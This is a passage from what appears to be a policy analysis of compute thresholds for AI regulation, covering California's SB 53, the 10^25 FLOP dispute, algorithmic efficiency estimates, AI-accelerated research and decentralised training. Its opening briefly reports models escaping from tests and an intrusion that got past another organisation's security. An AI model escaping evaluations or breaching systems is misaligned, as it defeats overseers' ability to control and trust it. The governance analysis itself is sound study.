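Most of the proposed remedies follow from this. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to make developers monitor models that are still in training or evaluation. It wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state published its own report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. The Governor of California's summary says the recommendations include wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies, and refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from tests. Wider reporting would address the definition, and standards for all companies would also reach developers below the 10^26 threshold.

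State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. It defined incidents more broadly, but it too applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. He is therefore right only if at least one of the two models exceeded both thresholds.

This case shows why a global enforcer would need to choose carefully what triggers its rules. A duty to report helps only if someone has defined the right incidents in advance. A ban on training such models would have prevented the test if the threshold had been low enough to cover them.

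### The dispute over 10^25

In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal AI safety law, citing biological attacks, widespread job losses and loss of human control. Anthropic's proposal would apply above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the proposed threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP that leading models take. Rules meant for those models would also bind smaller firms and independent developers, who are less able than Anthropic to bear a fixed cost.

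In December, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, gave the best reason for the lower threshold. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. If so, the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws misses some of the most capable models in the world. A company as large as Anthropic still counts as a large frontier developer, and has to publish a framework, if it has trained even one model above the threshold. But the duties to report on a new model and to notify the state of critical incidents apply only to models above 10^26 FLOP.

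Sacks and McCandlish disagree less about the facts than it seems. Some leading models may well take 10^27 operations to train while others reach the frontier with a tenth as much, because their developers have better methods or use more of their compute to run the model. A law that has to cover both kinds needs a threshold below the least compute used to train any model that poses the risk. For Anthropic's models, that means somewhere under 10^26 operations.

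Sacks is right that a small firm could cross 10^25 operations. At Heim and Koessler's prices, adjusted for the rate at which they say computing is getting cheaper, a run of that size now costs a little over $3 million in rented chips, which a start-up can afford after one good round of investment. Much useful work would still fall below the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 and Qwen3-8B both took less than 10^25 by the usual formula, so the threshold would not affect hobbyists or most university laboratories.

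Whether the cost of complying would ruin a small firm depends on the duties. A start-up could manage to publish one page about each model, but yearly outside audits and round-the-clock security would be a heavy burden. OpenAI has said that its own tighter security for training and testing was very expensive and caused long delays. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the executive Darren Kimura doubts smaller competitors could absorb such costs, and it raises the possibility that stricter rules would protect OpenAI's lead. The same suspicion applies to Anthropic. A lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the law, which is some evidence that it is sincere, but could still hurt its rivals more.

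A revenue test would answer most of Sacks's objection. If the law applied the heavy duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as California's does, a threshold of 10^25 would cover McCandlish's models and exempt almost every start-up. This is a sensible compromise for a regulator, but it would not suit a global enforcer, since a secret laboratory has no revenue.

### Too low and too high

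The American export limits, set in MTOPS, became too low as ordinary computers got faster. Harmless buyers ended up needing licences, and the government kept raising the limits. The state AI laws have the opposite problem. Their threshold of 10^26 operations has become too high because developers have learned to make frontier models with less compute, and Anthropic proposes lowering it.

A single threshold can suffer from both problems at once. The export controls did, since by 2000 they restricted desktop computers while buyers could link permitted machines into a forbidden one. The two bounds that Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart described make it possible to say when this will happen to training compute. Suppose, with invented starting points, that a limit can't reasonably go below what $3 million buys, which is now about 10^25 FLOP, and that the dangerous capability currently takes 10^27.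 At the rates assumed earlier, cheaper computing raises the first figure and better algorithms lower the second, so the gap shrinks about 4.1-fold a year, and a hundredfold gap closes in

ln 100 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.37) ≈ 3.3 years

After that, any compute threshold low enough to prevent the danger would also forbid amounts of compute that a start-up can afford. A regulator could still set the threshold that low, but it would then have to police thousands of small firms.

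The harm from setting a compute threshold too low or too high depends on what the threshold triggers. If it triggers only a reporting requirement, setting it too low means some harmless firms have to file reports. If it triggers a ban, setting it too low takes products away from people, and setting it too high permits what the ban was meant to prevent. A global enforcer would therefore want to err on the low side and keep lowering the threshold as methods improve, as Yudkowsky proposed.

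Democratic governments have found it much easier to raise compute thresholds than to lower them. Every change to the MTOPS limits in the table was an increase, because computer makers lost sales when the limit was too low and no company lost money when it was too high. The United States made an exception in 2023, when it tightened its chip rules at Nvidia's expense, but those rules were aimed at buyers in China, who can't vote in American elections. The proposed 10^25 threshold would impose costs on American firms, and Sacks objected to it within days.

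## How fast a given capability comes to need less training compute

How quickly an enforcer would have to lower a compute threshold depends on algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of training compute yields. Researchers usually express its growth as a yearly gain, g. If a capability takes C0 operations to train today, then after t years it takes

C = C0 ÷ g^t

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today will take 3.3 × 10^26 in a year and 3.7 × 10^25 in three years. The compute it needs will fall to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after a little over four years, or after two years if the yearly gain is tenfold.

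The word "algorithmic" is too narrow, because the measure also includes gains from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 guide by Anson Ho, describes two ways to estimate g. The simpler one is to choose a test score and measure how fast the lowest training compute used to reach it falls as new models come out. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and release date. Both require knowing each model's training compute, which companies often keep secret, and a test that stays useful for years. Few tests do, because models soon get nearly everything right.

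OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, which is five years older, but it does far better on a test of general knowledge. Ho used the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match it. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of roughly two to five each year.

### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

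The most cited figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It finds that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year that most people round to three. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.4- to 1.8-fold a year. The calculation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any time, which Ho now calls clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

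A newer study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. It assumes that

score = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the study compares models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods and data, which gives an average of 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The result is very sensitive to k. Meta's Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold gain and its Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one, and the full range is from 1 (no gain at all) to 50.

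The highest estimates are of something slightly different, which is how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) uses the models that set a new low for training compute at each capability level between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and 57-fold a year in a weighted average. The method is noisy, with results for individual levels ranging from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and Scher's overall guess is 20-fold.

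Readers of the full version on LessWrong objected that developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests, and that newer models use more compute when they answer. One of these critics still forecast that the training compute needed to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025 would fall about thirteenfold within a year. The disagreement was mostly about the method, and both sides expected a reduction well above threefold.

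Insiders' guesses vary too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the gain at about fourfold a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Ho's best guess in February 2026 was tenfold once all stages of training are counted, though he said that guess could easily change.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Years for a requirement to fall from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
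| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI's guide | 10 | 2 to 50 | 2.0 |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20 | 2 to 200 | 1.5 |

The threefold rate assumed in earlier calculations is therefore at the low end. At a tenfold rate, an actor with a thousandth of the money needed for a forbidden run could afford it in 2.6 years instead of 4.8. An agency that lowered its ceiling once a year would need a tenfold safety margin instead of a threefold one.

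### Gains that appear mostly at large scale

The formula uses the same g for every amount of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by removing recent improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Most had improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, the improvements they tested, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, increased efficiency 7.9-fold. Even with other researchers' estimates for improvements they didn't test, the total at small scale was less than a hundredfold, while the 2024 estimate implies 22,000-fold for the same period.

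Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The researchers extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and found that switching to the transformer gave a 352-fold gain at that scale. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data gave another 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At that pace, a requirement of 10^27 FLOP would take more than six years to fall to 10^25.

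Small developers may have gained much less from better algorithms than the headline estimates suggest. Gundlach and colleagues think a decade of better algorithms may have given someone training with 10^16 operations only a twentyfold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they credit to better chips. They conclude that progress in algorithms has favoured companies with large computing budgets.

That is little comfort to an enforcer, because "small" here means 10^16 operations, which one H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs in about 25 seconds. A start-up can afford roughly 10^25 operations, more than 700 times the amount that counts as large in the extrapolation. Any rival that could plausibly threaten an enforcer would have enough compute to benefit from methods that work better at scale.

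Dependence on scale could still help an enforcer in another way. If methods save less at smaller scales, each reduction in the compute requirement shrinks the savings from later methods, and the formula overstates how far the requirement will fall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example where capability equals min(A, T) × T, with A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't increase capability until somebody trains with more compute. In that case, a cap on training compute would also cap the benefit of research, and a fixed threshold could last indefinitely.

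The same paper suggests a less convenient explanation. Developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up and had no reason to look for others. Under a ban, they would look for methods that work below the limit.

The experimental evidence for dependence on scale is also limited. The largest models that Gundlach's team trained had 29 million parameters, about 1/14,000 as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and Ho points out that the results extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for the same effect in published results and found it negligible. Gundlach's experiments also did not test the effect of training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the recent gains. Companies now spend billions of dollars on filtering data, writing new examples and building practice tasks. Better data might help small training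 runs as much as large ones, but nobody seems to have measured this well.

### Why prices fall faster than compute requirements

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That figure is the wrong one to use in the formula for g, because it measures what a user pays to run a model, not the compute needed to train it.

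Prices fall because chips get better, competition squeezes profit margins, and models need less computation to produce a good answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the last of these. It looks only at open models, which sell close to cost because many companies can host them, and then divides out the fall in hardware prices. This leaves a decline of about threefold a year.

Developers can also use more compute in training so that a model needs less to run, either by training a small model for much longer or by having it learn from a large one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training compute can cut the compute for each answer about tenfold. The price of a capability can therefore fall while the compute used to train the model rises. If the training compute needed for a capability fell threefold each year, a 10^27 ceiling would need to drop to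 3.7 × 10^25 after three years. An agency that instead lowered the ceiling by a factor of 13 each year would reach 4.6 × 10^23 and ban models far below the dangerous level.

The cost of a training run falls faster than its compute requirement because chips also improve. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance that a dollar buys on AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, somewhat faster than the rate Heim and Koessler cited. Combined with a threefold gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of training a given capability by a factor of about 4.5 each year.

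### Followers catch up while leaders move ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes an access effect, in which a capability spreads to more actors, and a performance effect, in which the leaders make further gains.

Suppose a leader can train with 10^27 FLOP and a follower with 10^25, and efficiency triples every year. After 4.2 years, the follower can match the leader's present model. By then, the leader can train a model that would take 10^29 FLOP with today's methods, even if it has bought no more chips. In practice, leaders do buy more chips. Training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*.

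The performance effect also weakens a fixed ban, because it lets a legal run achieve more. If training efficiency triples every year, a run of 10^27 FLOP five years from now will achieve what would take 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP today.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of how soon others follow in practice. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from test scores that on 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months. Epoch AI's review of 2025 found that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

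Efficiency alone probably doesn't explain such short lags. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, three months of progress reduces the compute requirement by a factor of only 1.8, and six months by 3.2. A follower that uses far less compute than these gains would allow must also be drawing on something else, such as published methods or the leader's outputs, while one with a similar amount of compute to the leader may just have started later.

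The lag is the time it takes before anyone can have a capability without training a model. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, other users need no training compute, so a threshold on training can no longer restrict access to the capability. A ban would have to stop the first developer from training the model, or at least from releasing it.

### What a count of training compute leaves out

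One large omission, as Hooker argued, is inference compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models had about the same benefit as using ten times more training compute, though reasoning models cost more to run. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the training thresholds in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's order don't address inference compute.

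A model is trained once, but it uses inference compute for every answer. An actor that relied on extra inference compute to run a million AI researchers would still need a very large number of chips, which an inspector could look for. An actor that needed only a few answers would use the extra compute only a few times. A limit on training compute is therefore weakest against dangers that take a small amount of very capable work.

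The other large omission is distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the capability of the larger model it learned from and took about 3 per cent of the compute to train. If an inspector counts only the smaller model's training run, that model looks about thirty times more efficient than it is. Aguirre's counting rule is meant to prevent this by including the compute of any model that supplied training data. The rule requires someone to know where the data came from, because the text itself doesn't show how much compute was used to train the model that wrote it.

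Epoch AI's guide notes that distillation can reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but can't by itself take anyone past the best existing model. If a worldwide ban held from the start, rivals would have no forbidden model to learn from. They would also lack the other advantage followers have, which is knowing that a capability is possible and roughly how someone achieved it. The catch-up rates of 16- to 60-fold depend partly on these advantages, so the slower estimates for leading models, from about threefold to tenfold, are a better guide to how long such a ban would last.

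The faster rates would apply after a single successful violation, because if one developer crossed the line and sold access to its model, everyone else could distill their own models from it. A ban that came too late would have the same problem, since companies would already have trained models above the limit. McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Distillation and longer reasoning could also be part of the reason for that, though the company hasn't said so.

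### Would a ban slow the search for better methods?

If researchers need large training runs to discover better methods, a ban on such runs would keep its own compute threshold effective for longer. Peter Barnett's 2025 study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is the most direct test of this. He listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no training compute, because they perform the same calculation faster and researchers could check them without training a whole model, though some of the nine needed a large cluster for a short time.

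Strict caps would still have allowed about half of these innovations, but among those that needed a significant amount of compute, the total required rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continues, a typical innovation in this group will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s in 2028.

A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP would hardly affect research of that size, because it would still allow an experiment a thousand times larger. A ban above 10^24, as in Miotti's treaty and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, would begin to interfere with it, particularly if researchers had to test a method in one large run instead of many small ones.

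The study's figures could be too low or too high. Papers report the experiments that worked, so the totals omit failures. They also omit later tests to confirm that a method still helps at full scale, companies' secret research, and most work on later stages of training. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to economise. Under a ban they could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

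Gundlach and colleagues are more optimistic about what limits on compute could do. A method whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers who can't run large ones might never notice it. Ho quotes Alex Paino, an OpenAI researcher, on ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Researchers need large experiments to identify either kind.

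The transformer shows that such an experiment can be small. It is the clearest example of a method that favours scale, yet its advantage was already obvious with the compute its inventors had. By one estimate that Gundlach's team cites, the advantage was 20- to 50-fold at around 10^19 operations. A laboratory that obeyed a 10^27 limit could train with a hundred million times that much compute. Some future method might need even more before it showed any benefit, but an enforcer could hardly rely on that being true of every important method. A high cap would stop developers from exploiting new methods in the largest runs, but would do little to stop them from finding methods that make smaller runs more dangerous.

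### When AI does the research

All of these estimates come from years in which people did most of the research. AI systems now do a growing share of it. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining how much difference this makes. They looked at internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

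Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI assistance. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyses the test results, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

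Some of the acceleration has causes other than AI assistance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to the arrival of reasoning models. METR likewise thinks that other factors contributed more than AI assistance did in late 2025.

METR measured capability rather than efficiency, so its result doesn't directly give a new value of g. But if efficiency improved twice as fast, each year would bring two years' worth of gains, and g would become g². A threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and a tenfold gain would become hundredfold. The time for a requirement to fall from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP would halve, to 2.1 years if g was originally 3 and to one year if it was 10. With the more cautious acceleration of 1.4, the threefold gain would become 4.7-fold and the fall would take three years.

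Progress could also keep accelerating if better AI does better research and so produces better AI. Tadepalli models this with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In his model, the process sustains itself only if the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it does per unit of compute both grow fast enough. Because further improvements get harder to find, each doubling of cumulative research has to make AI more than twice as efficient in its use of compute. He estimates that this efficiency has been growing 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers at leading companies has grown 2.4-fold a year. That implies each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough.

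Progress takes off in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains affects the outcome more than everything else in the model combined. Progress takes off in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

The only compute in Tadepalli's model is what the AI researchers run on, so a ban on large training runs would not by itself stop the process he describes. Such a ban might stop it if better methods bring gains only in large runs, as Gundlach's team suspects. Ho finds that argument suggestive and now considers a runaway acceleration less likely than he did, though he doesn't rule it out. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

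An enforcer could respond to faster progress by revising its ceiling more often. If efficiency improved a hundredfold a year, a ceiling revised annually would need a hundredfold margin, so preventing a capability that currently takes 10^27 FLOP would mean banning every run above 10^25. With monthly revisions, the margin would shrink to a factor of about 1.5. But the enforcer would need to know every month how efficient the best methods were, and companies guard that information closely. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster.

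## Computing power spread across many small sites and owners

A compute ceiling at the right level helps only if the enforcer can find the computers that could be used to exceed it. The earlier examples assumed one rival with one stock of chips, but computing power can be scattered. A developer can train one model across many sites, so that no single building holds enough chips for a forbidden run. Or many owners can each hold a legal number of chips that together would be enough for a forbidden run, even if nobody has started one. Splitting a forbidden run across sites makes it harder to detect but still illegal, while the owners in the second case have broken no limit on training compute.

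### Why training used to need one large cluster

In each training step, the chips divide up a batch of text, calculate how the model's parameters should change, and combine their results before any of them moves on. The chips have to exchange updates several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains, and one broken chip holds up all the rest. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty processors or memory.

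Links inside a data centre carry hundreds of gigabits per second, about a thousand times as much as a good internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that one exchange of updates for DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters in total, would take about eight days over a typical home connection. At that rate, the roughly 235,000 exchanges used to train V3 would take some 5,000 years.

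But the sites don't have to communicate at every step. In a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. This cuts communication 500-fold with a small loss of quality, and would reduce the 5,000 years to ten. Developers have eliminated much of the remaining delay by compressing what the sites send, or by giving each site only part of the model.

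The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which reduces efficiency. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a run at one site. If so, 10^27 operations spread that widely would produce a model about as good as 1.7 × 10^26 operations in a single data centre. A legal threshold set in operations is therefore stricter on distributed training than on ordinary training, as long as someone detects the run.

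Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe two very different groups that use these methods. Large companies link their own data centres because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. Start-ups and volunteers pool computers that belong to many people, and aim to do without a central coordinator. Kryś and colleagues call this second approach decentralised training.

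A single company that spreads its training across many sites shouldn't worry an enforcer very much. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would use almost as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and one organisation would be responsible for all of them. Epoch AI also expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they spread training this way.

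### The decentralised record so far

The largest decentralised run that anyone has publicly documented seems to be Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how contributors trained it over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable machines could join without approval, and a scoring system rewarded those whose updates improved the model. The compute figures in this table come from the usual formula:

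| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience (2025 checkpoint) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Anyone |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | Anyone |

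Training Covenant-72B took about half the compute that Miotti's treaty and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would allow, a twentieth of the European threshold, and about a two-hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Meta used about 80 times as much compute as Covenant-72B to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP is about 2,100 times Covenant-72B's total.

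Covenant performs respectably for the amount of compute used to train it. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge it got 67.1 per cent right, slightly ahead of Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained with nearly twice as much compute. Llama 2 did better on several other tests, and Covenant's developers may have had better data, so the results don't cleanly compare training methods. Still, Covenant scored far higher on the general knowledge test than INTELLECT-1, which got 32.7 per cent, and the unfinished Consilience, which got 24.2 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

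Pluralis-8B is much smaller but was perhaps harder to engineer. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed, joining 669 times and dropping out 607 times in total. Avraham and colleagues report that the network processed about 170,000 tokens a second and was 63 per cent as efficient as a data centre. By the usual formula, that is as much useful work as 22 H100s would do at 40 per cent of peak speed.

### How far decentralised training could grow

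At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. Their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect this to happen within the decade. It thinks the methods would probably work at frontier scale, but doubts that decentralised projects can gather enough computers.

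It uses two older networks to estimate how many they might gather. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at about 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second, enough for a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. The machines that run the Bitcoin currency are worth about $30 billion, and a data centre costing as much could carry out a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

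A decentralised training network the size of Folding@home would stay well below Aguirre's cap, while one the size of Bitcoin's would exceed it. Bitcoin attracts so much equipment because its miners earn money. To attract as much, a network training a forbidden model would have to offer contributors a comparable reward, even though taking part would be a crime. Folding@home may therefore be the better guide to how large such a network would grow under a ban, unless a rich sponsor pays.

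Enforcers also need to consider when decentralised projects could reach a fixed legal limit. The industry is interested in whether they will catch up with the frontier, which they may never do because it keeps moving. If the largest decentralised training run grew twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B's level in March 2026, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in spring 2027 and 10^27 in autumn 2028. Decentralised projects would reach the limit sooner if it were lowered as methods improved.

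Growth in decentralised training may already have slowed. At twentyfold a year, the record would now be about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but nobody seems to have published a larger run than Covenant-72B since March. Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, trained its larger INTELLECT-3 in the ordinary centralised way. Nine months and a handful of projects are too little evidence to be sure of a slowdown, but a developer with access to one big cluster has little reason to accept the drawbacks of training over the internet.

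### The risks for an enforcer

In 2024 Dean Ball argued in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional, that decentralised training could let developers hide the full scale of their computing from governments. He wasn't sure it would work across data centres with different owners. The Covenant and Pluralis runs have since shown that it does, at a modest scale.

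Kryś and colleagues list four risks of decentralised training. It could spread advanced capabilities to people who could never afford a cluster. It could make large runs harder to detect, because the usual signs are a huge building and its electricity supply. It could leave a run without an off switch, since a network with no central coordinator carries on when any one machine stops. It also makes it easier to split a run into pieces that each fall below a reporting limit, which they call compute structuring. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found by modelling that developers could exceed existing and proposed compute thresholds using hardware below the proposed registration limits, at a cost that rises steeply with scale.

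Computing that no one can shut off is still mostly a concern for the future. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no project had achieved the stated aim of full decentralisation, and the two largest open runs of 2026 still had obvious points where they could be stopped. A single gatekeeper program admitted every machine to the Pluralis run. In the Covenant run, a validator decided whose updates counted, and contributors exchanged those updates through one company's cloud storage. An enforcer with authority over a few firms could have stopped either project quickly.

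Projects like these also have to recruit strangers, and an enforcer can read the invitations too. An open network is therefore easy to notice, though it may become hard to stop. A single developer that spreads its own computers across many sites does not need to advertise, but an enforcer who finds out has someone to prosecute.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, inspectors could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs within a decade. Kryś and colleagues are less pessimistic about limits on hardware and expect export controls to remain useful. Low-communication methods change where the chips can be, but don't reduce the number a developer needs, and the companies with the most chips can adopt any method that volunteers invent.

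They also see benefits that a strict ban might sacrifice. Models with many owners could keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Hospitals or car makers could contribute to training without handing over private data, because it would never leave their computers.

### The world's stock of chips

People can accumulate chips without training a model. According to Epoch AI, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were probably running. One per cent of the chips sold, or 200,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 10^27 operations in about five months at 40 per cent of peak speed.

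Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Growth in the capacity added each quarter has slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Ownership is becoming more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* reports that Google alone holds around a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022. A quarter of 20 million H100-equivalents is five million. Google would reach 10^27 FLOP in about six days if it used all of them on one run, though it can't do this in practice.

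An enforcer could learn a great deal by monitoring five companies, but it would have to inspect many sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites a survey of more than 60 very large AI data centres, some unfinished, which account for roughly 27 per cent of deployed AI compute. Much of the rest is presumably at smaller or less well documented sites, so inspectors would probably find more chips through sales records than through satellite photographs.

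The 29 per cent that the five companies don't own comes to nearly six million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names some of the other owners, such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, but assigns a "significant minority" of the world's compute to "Other". It also leaves out chips smuggled into China. Estimates are imprecise even for well-known laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind.

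A limit on each owner's computing power would not limit the total. If no owner could hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, a figure invented for illustration, the chips sold by the end of 2025 would be enough for 200 owners at that limit. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, there would be enough for 1,250 two years later. Owners could also combine their chips. Ten owners at the limit could cut the time for a training run of 10^27 FLOP from ten months to one, or somewhat more after the losses from distributed training.

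### Adding up what one party controls

Banking law has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer could avoid the report by making two deposits of $6,000, so a bank must add up all the cash it knows was deposited by or for one person on the same day. In 1986 Congress also made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, even if the money is legal. Kryś and colleagues take their term from this offence, which is called structuring.

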